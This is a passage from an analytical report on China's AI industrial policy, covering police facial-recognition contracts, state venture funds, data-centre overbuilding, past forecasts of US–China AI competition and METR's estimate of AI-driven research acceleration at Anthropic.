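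The economists attribute this to a firm's ability to use the same data more than once. A firm that trains a model on street video to follow a suspect from one camera to the next can then adapt the model, or reuse the video, to follow shoppers around a department store. An engineer busy with the police system can't also work on the store's, so a contract could have reduced commercial output, but the benefit of the data seems to have outweighed the lost engineering time.

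The causal claim depends mainly on the assumption that, without the extra data, both groups would have increased their output equally. Firms with data-rich contracts started with more capital ($35 million on average, against $20 million for the others) and had already made more software. These differences don't invalidate the comparison, because the method removes fixed differences between firms, and the two groups' output had followed similar paths before the contracts. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues excluded contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, excluded those from firms' home provinces, and controlled for local wealth and contract value.

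The economists didn't observe what data each firm received, so they used the number of cameras as a proxy. They also looked only at first contracts and treated any later ones as part of the effect. If police in places with many cameras tend to place repeat orders, some of the apparent benefit of data comes from having a regular customer.

The study is good evidence that one kind of state support helped the facial-recognition industry. It can't show whether the 2017 plan worked, because its method removes anything that affected all facial-recognition firms at once, including national AI policy.

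### Unrest and police purchases

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after local unrest. The purchases also seem to have made it harder to protest, as the police wanted, and that is part of what it means to say this state support worked. Some weather makes protests more likely, and a large increase in a prefecture's stock of police AI (one standard deviation) cut the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter.

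Firms that won their first police contract just after unrest registered about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. Roughly half of the extra products were commercial. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the analysis using only the unrest that weather would predict. They did this in case unrest is more common in places where the software business is booming anyway.

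A harder test compared police contracts with other government contracts in the same places with unrest. Police contracts still led to about ten more products than the others. When the researchers also controlled for firm size and contract value, the difference fell to four and was no longer statistically significant, although it remained significant in the version based on weather. They considered this test too strict because contracts help firms partly through money. That objection is reasonable, but the results don't show how much of the benefit came from surveillance work and how much from large payments.

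The result for exports is less reliable. Police contracts raised a firm's chance of starting to export by 3 to 4 percentage points, yet only 1% of the firms with such contracts exported. The mismatch probably arises because the calculation gave more weight to firms with many subsidiaries. If so, the finding depends on a few large groups.

Beraja and colleagues found no sign that firms without contracts suffered, as they might have if contract winners had hired away their engineers. They classed the new software mostly as small inventions, and did not claim that China's AI innovation comes mainly from repression.

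### Government venture capital

China's guidance funds are state venture capital funds that buy stakes in young companies. Their growth began before AI became a national priority. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) dates the rapid increase from 2014 and links it to a reform of the budget law.

In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced investments through as many as four layers of funds to 9,623 AI firms. Government funds were spread more evenly across the country than private funds, which cluster on the rich coast. At the time of investment, the average government-backed firm had produced a third as much software as the average privately backed firm.

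The government-backed firms then grew faster, increasing their software output by around 500% by the end of 2023, but the privately backed firms still produced more software in total. The same increase in output is a larger percentage for a firm that starts with less. A company that goes from two products to 12 has grown by 500%, while one that goes from six to 24 has grown by only 300% but added more products (18 against 10).

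Private investors often followed the state. The government invested first in 71% of the 4,115 AI firms that received both government money and private venture capital. But more than half of the AI firms the government backed had received no private venture capital, so private money followed government money in only about 30% of all government-backed AI firms.

Private investors were much more likely to follow the government into a firm when officials had picked it directly than when the money had passed through another fund. This is better evidence that government money attracted private money than the fact that the government invested first. Many government funds have rules about what stage of company to invest in, so they may invest earlier for that reason alone. The pattern was strongest for firms with little software, about which outsiders had the least information. Private investors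 seem to have treated the government's choice as useful information, which could be about the firm's quality or its connections in government.

The study is descriptive, and its title does not mean that the state is good at venture capital. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* says it is unclear whether the innovation justifies the money. Answering that would require estimating what the same firms would have done without the money.

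### Duplicated projects and idle data centres

ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* calls the overall record of guidance funds "underwhelming". Many raised less than planned or failed to invest what they had, and too many had overlapping priorities. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study from the American research institute RAND, also cites corruption, short-term thinking and rules that require local funds to invest in their own areas. Those rules complicate the venture-capital findings, because local knowledge may help a fund find good firms nearby, but a fund that has to invest nearby will also back bad ones.

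Data centres are the most visible example of waste. Local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched more than 500 AI data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, according to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*, and over 150 were operating by early 2025. Developers put many in remote areas with cheap power, too far from cities to give users quick answers. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* attributes much of the overbuilding to competition between local governments.

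AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) reported that up to 80% of China's new computing capacity was unused. That figure is the top of a range, and it reached the English-language press through a single *MIT Technology Review* investigation that cited Chinese news outlets. It is also out of date. By July 2026, Moonshot was turning away subscribers because it lacked computing power. Either the idle capacity had been put to use by then, or much of it was the wrong type and in the wrong location, which would be more worrying for the planners.

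Sixth Tone makes a more hopeful comparison with "dark fiber", the unused optical cable left over from the internet boom, which later provided cheap capacity for new services. A data centre in Zhengzhou was reportedly already giving free computing vouchers to local companies. The comparison works better for the buildings and power lines than for the chips, which lose most of their value within a few years.

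Patents are a less clear case. Subsidies may have inflated the number of AI patents, but share prices suggest that many of them are worth something.

Studies of Chinese industrial policy in general mostly reach negative conclusions. DiPippo and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that misallocated resources have lowered China's productivity by about 1.2% and its output by up to 2%. They also cite research showing that more productive firms were less likely to receive subsidies, and that productivity often stagnated or fell at the firms that did. None of this evidence is specific to AI, where state support may work better than in most industries because the government leaves much of the work to private companies.

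DiPippo and his co-authors also point out that some of the waste may be hard to separate from the success. When twenty cities back rival producers of the same product, most of the money is lost, but the companies that survive the price war can be very good, as happened with solar panels and electric cars. This argument is less convincing for data centres, because an empty one in Inner Mongolia puts little competitive pressure on others.

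*Full Stack*, RAND's study of AI policy by Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025), attributes most of the industry's growth to private technology firms but concludes that state support has made the industry more competitive, despite inefficient allocation of chips. The newer RAND study, which DiPippo also worked on, is more guarded about cause and effect. Beijing often increases its support for industries that are already doing well, so success may reflect "reinforcement rather than creation". Both conclusions are expert judgements rather than measurements, and the newer study's is closer to what the evidence can support.

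### Why the results may not extend to frontier models

The facial-recognition result depends on the police having valuable data, such as street video, that companies couldn't easily get elsewhere. Street video is of little use for teaching a model to write software. Frontier language models learn mostly from text and code, much of it on the open web, where American developers can get it too.

Compute is scarcer than data for frontier models, and it can't be shared the way data can. A chip analysing police video can't train a chatbot at the same time. For a company short of chips, a large government contract might even slow work on its next model.

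The companies' histories suggest the same. ITIF distinguishes China's older AI "dragons", such as SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, which focused on recognising faces and images, from the newer "tigers" that build language models, such as Moonshot and MiniMax. SenseTime made the transition for a while, and in June 2024 its chatbot tied with DeepSeek's on SuperCLUE, a test of Chinese-language ability. But by September 2026, the three best Chinese models on Epoch's index came from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

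The result probably extends better to applied AI that relies on other public records. Beraja and colleagues suggest health and satellite data as examples, which governments hold in large amounts. A company that analyses scans for public hospitals could use what it learns to build products for private ones, if privacy rules allow it.

Research on subsidised computing would be more relevant to frontier models than further studies of cameras. At least 16 local governments have offered companies vouchers for computing, according to ITIF. A useful study would compare start-ups that narrowly qualified for the vouchers with ones that narrowly missed out.

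### DeepSeek and the national champions

DeepSeek was not on the science ministry's national team, and a hedge fund paid for its early work, not a government guidance fund. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), R1's success seemingly surprised China's leaders, who then offered their support. A Chinese company could therefore get near the frontier without the government first choosing it as a champion.

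At least one official champion, Alibaba, has done well. It was on the national team and now makes one of China's best models. But the ministry had assigned it to city management, so officials picked a strong company without predicting what it would be good at.

DeepSeek also benefited from the state indirectly. Most of its researchers trained at Chinese universities. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, attributes the rise of developers like DeepSeek to global open-source communities and a protected home market. *China's AI industrial policy* (Chan, 2025) adds that state-backed laboratories such as Shanghai AI Laboratory play a key role in basic research and developing talent. This help reaches companies with and without direct state support, so studies that compare the two groups can't detect it. It could easily matter more than the contracts and investments that economists can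 measure.

DeepSeek is only one company, and it attracts attention because it succeeded. At least 262 Chinese start-ups were competing to launch generative AI products in 2024, and most are now obscure. To learn whether official backing helps, researchers would have to count the failures among companies with and without it. DeepSeek's later models will be even harder to interpret, because the government overlooked the company at first but now wants it to succeed.

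## Past forecasts and the outlook for 2030

DeepSeek's R1 seemingly surprised even China's leaders, who presumably knew the country's AI industry better than most forecasters. The best-known predictions about the US and China did fairly well on the use of AI but badly on who would build the most capable models.

### Kai-Fu Lee's four waves

In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, Kai-Fu Lee divided AI into four "waves". For each wave, he split 100 points between the United States and China, once for 2018 and once as a forecast for five years later.

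| Wave | Typical uses | US–China, 2018 | Forecast for 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | Recommending videos and products | 50–50 | 40–60 | Probably right |
| Business AI | Detecting fraud, pricing loans | 90–10 | 70–30 | Open |
| Perception AI | Recognising faces and speech | 40–60 | 20–80 | Right for surveillance, doubtful elsewhere |
| Autonomous AI | Self-driving cars, drones, robots | 90–10 | 50–50 | Roughly right |

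Lee's points have no unit, so nobody can show that 80 was a better forecast than 65. It is easier to judge whether China gained ground.

Lee's forecast for internet AI came true. ByteDance's TikTok won a huge American audience with a feed that learns from what people watch, and Meta and Google copied the format. Shen's *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (2026) reports a similar view from experts, though three years after Lee's deadline. In perception AI, Chinese police bought facial recognition on a large scale, but by 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could also describe photographs, a skill Lee's ratings didn't cover. Lee's boldest forecast, for autonomous AI, holds up reasonably well. By 2023 Baidu and Waymo were both carrying passengers in driverless cars, and China's DJI dominated the consumer drone market.

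If the four categories are weighted equally, Lee's figures give China 32.5 points out of 100 in 2018 and 55 in 2023. He was therefore predicting that China would overtake the United States in using AI, which goes further than the usual claim of parity. Lee ran Sinovation Ventures, which invests in Chinese technology companies, so he had a financial reason to be optimistic about them. However, he gave China only 10 points in two of the four categories for 2018, which suggests he wasn't simply promoting those companies.

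Lee made more precise predictions in BCG's *How AI Will Reshape Companies, Industries, and Nations*, an interview from shortly before the book came out. He expected driverless trucks on highways before driverless cars on city streets. The reverse happened. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public in 2020, and regular driverless trucking in Texas began only in 2025. He also expected American companies to keep their markets in English-speaking countries and Western Europe, where he saw little chance for Chinese companies, and he expected China to do well in Africa, Southeast Asia and Islamic countries. DeepSeek's growth in Africa fits this prediction, but TikTok's American audience and Airbnb's use of Qwen don't.

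### From discovery to implementation, and back

Lee based his forecasts on the view that deep learning was the great discovery and that most of the remaining work was putting it to use, as happened with electricity. While discoveries require elite scientists, implementing them requires many competent engineers, ambitious entrepreneurs, a helpful government and plenty of data, and he thought China was at least as well placed as the United States in most of these.

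Lee expected more data to beat a cleverer algorithm once a company had enough computing power and decent engineers. He told BCG that data improves a product and the better product brings in more data, which makes it hard for newcomers to catch up. Countries with more people and "more lenient use of data" would therefore have an advantage. Researchers also published quickly, so a country that was second in research wouldn't miss much.

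This described recommendation feeds and facial recognition well, and the later studies of Chinese police contracts support it. It fits language models badly because they learn mainly from public text, so records of Chinese shopping and bike rides were of little use for training them.

Companies also turned out to benefit from continually adding compute, not just from reaching a certain amount. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that a language model's prediction error fell roughly in proportion to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the compute used in training. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cut the error by about 11%. This gave companies a reason to keep buying chips, and from 2022 the United States limited China's purchases of advanced ones.

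Discoveries also continued, as chatbots and reasoning models showed. Lee had treated another breakthrough on the scale of deep learning as a wild card, and thought Google was the company most likely to make it. Google's researchers had published the transformer a year before his book came out.

In 2023 Lee founded a language-model company, 01.AI. By early 2025 it had given up training the largest models and was building business products on DeepSeek's. This is only one company, but its change of plan illustrates how expensive it had become to train frontier models.

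His argument about engineers has held up better than his argument about data. R1, which followed OpenAI's first reasoning model by four months, shows that good engineers can implement a discovery very fast. But if discoveries keep coming, a country that is only good at implementing them will stay behind the country that makes them.

### Schmidt's dates and the commission's decade

In November 2017, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a Washington conference that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. Schmidt said he was taking these dates from the Chinese government, and they match those in the State Council's plan. He was urging Washington to spend more on research and admit more foreign talent, policies that would also have helped Google.

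Schmidt was wrong about the most capable models on both dates that have passed. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and Chinese developers took about a year to announce models of similar size. At the end of 2025, the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index was still American. In September 2026, *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) described rapid Chinese progress but reported that China was still closing the gap, implying that it remained behind. Schmidt can claim to have been right about patents and the number of papers, but that was a much easier prediction because China already ranked second in the world in both in 2017.

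The commission that Schmidt later chaired was more careful. In March 2021 it gave China a reasonable chance of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation within a decade, or by early 2031. To confirm the warning, Chinese models would need to hold first place for about a year, on several indexes and on tests their developers hadn't seen. American laboratories would also have to rely on Chinese methods more than Chinese laboratories rely on American ones.

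The commissioners' warning that China could overtake the United States in AI is hard to refute, because it described only a possibility. They also issued it to get the government to act, and the government has since restricted chip sales. If China is still second in 2031, the commissioners can say their warning helped keep China from taking the lead.

### Current forecasts for 2030

Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) contains one of the few explicit judgements about the 2030 goal. The report compared the two countries on funding, regulation, talent, diffusion, model performance and compute, and found that China trailed or had no clear lead in each. It concluded that China was unlikely to "sustainably surpass" the United States by 2030 but would be a close second, with Chinese models possibly ahead at times or in some sectors.

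American intelligence agencies use "unlikely" to mean a probability of 20% to 45%, so if Recorded Future's analysts meant the same, they thought China had a substantial chance. They also acknowledged that a new algorithm or better agents could shift the balance before 2030. Recorded Future sells intelligence about security threats, so it has more to gain from exaggerating China's strength than from playing it down. That makes its conclusion a little more credible, but the analysis dates from May 2025, before most of the models and chip rules that matter now.

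Chinese developers have been at least as cautious. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote much of its own to research. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said at the same event that the gap might be widening. Chinese executives have some reason to be modest, since talk of overtaking America invites stricter export controls, but Lin's explanation is specific and matches Moonshot's shortage of capacity six months later.

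American companies' forecasts tend to match what they want from the government. In May 2026, Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028. In the favourable one, the United States and its allies block smuggling and distillation and may "lock in a 12-24 month lead". In the other, they don't, and China stays close. Anthropic competes with the companies these measures would hurt. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding compared Anthropic's policy papers to religious dogma, partly because he thought the company was unwilling to consider evidence against its beliefs.

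Nvidia has the opposite interest, because it wants to sell chips to China. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, but softened the remark within hours. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* counters that the US leads by about seven months because it has around ten times as much compute. Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic similarly told the Senate that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", and above all on making AI chips in large numbers. If that is right, forecasts for 2030 depend mostly on each country's access to AI chips.

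Extending past trends avoids these conflicts of interest, but the result depends on which company represents each country. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated the yearly rise in ECI points at 25 for Anthropic, 16.2 for Z.ai, 14.3 for OpenAI and 13.8 for Moonshot. Z.ai was gaining about two points a year on OpenAI but falling about nine points a year further behind Anthropic. Anthropic's trend is a poor guide to 2030 because it depends heavily on one model, Mythos Preview, whose score is an estimate. Without that model, Anthropic's yearly rise falls to 18.1 points.

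A panel of forecasters answering precisely worded questions would be better evidence, because someone could score the answers later. The evaluation group METR ran a pilot study of this kind, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), but it was about how much AI might speed up AI research, not which country would lead. The size of that speed-up may be the bigger uncertainty.

### What METR found at Anthropic

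In the introduction to its August 2025 pilot study, METR wrote that AI agents might be "under a decade" away from matching human researchers on difficult, months-long projects. A year later, METR was investigating whether AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, though other ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

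Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to make its progress look fast. But its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also reported METR's view that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

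The finding also covers only one company, Anthropic. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. Anthropic may have pulled ahead of other developers, or its earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper.

### How a short lead could grow

Suppose the leader and the follower both gain 14 ECI points a year, and the follower is eight points, or seven months, behind. AI then doubles the leader's pace to 28 points a year, while the follower's pace doesn't change. After a year the gap is 22 points. The backward-looking lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, has grown only from seven months to a little over nine. But the follower, still gaining 14 points a year, needs 19 months to reach the leader's current level.

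If the follower gets the same boost seven months after the leader did, the lag returns to seven months, but the gap settles at about 16 points, twice what it was, because both are now progressing twice as fast. If progress keeps accelerating because better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, even a constant lag could become a very large difference in capability.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much help the researchers must be getting. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. In the simplest version of the model, research output depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments:

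research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, doubling research output takes four times the labour. Better models also come from training compute, whose growth hadn't sped up, so Cotra estimated that research output must have risen two- to threefold to double the overall pace of progress. That requires four to nine times the labour, and perhaps ten times by now, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times.

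Under the same formula, China's shortage of chips could matter more in future. A laboratory with researchers and AI assistants as good as a rival's but a tenth of the compute for experiments would produce only about a third as much research. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for his company, but bans on advanced chips were.

### Why the gap might not grow

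The limit on experiments applies to the leader too. A large training run takes weeks, however quickly an AI system writes the code for it. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, argues that work other than coding can hold back progress. If coding were half of a researcher's work and AI made it instantaneous, output could at most double, because the other half would take as long as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the details are redacted. Diminishing returns also mean that AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

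Chinese laboratories can also learn from what the leader has done. A published method spares them the failed experiments that came before it, and scaling01 suggests that catching up is easier partly because followers can see from the frontier which direction to take. A faster leader also gives its rivals a better model to distil. But rivals get these benefits only if the leader publishes its methods or releases its models. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently intends to withhold what would help its rivals.

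Unreleased models are even harder to copy, because a Chinese company has to query a model to distil it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when its internal models are included. Public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, so a chart of them might not show the lead growing until much later.

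Chinese developers may get the same kind of help from their own models. Anthropic's acceleration began around October 2025, and by July 2026 Kimi K3 was better than any model publicly available when it began. K3 also writes fast code for graphics chips, which lets researchers run more experiments on the chips they have. If AI assistance starts to speed up development once models reach a certain level of capability, it may already be doing so at Moonshot, though Moonshot has fewer chips to run the assistants on. Chinese scores would then start rising by well over 14 points a year during 2027. If they don't, and American scores keep rising at their recent pace, the American lead will widen.
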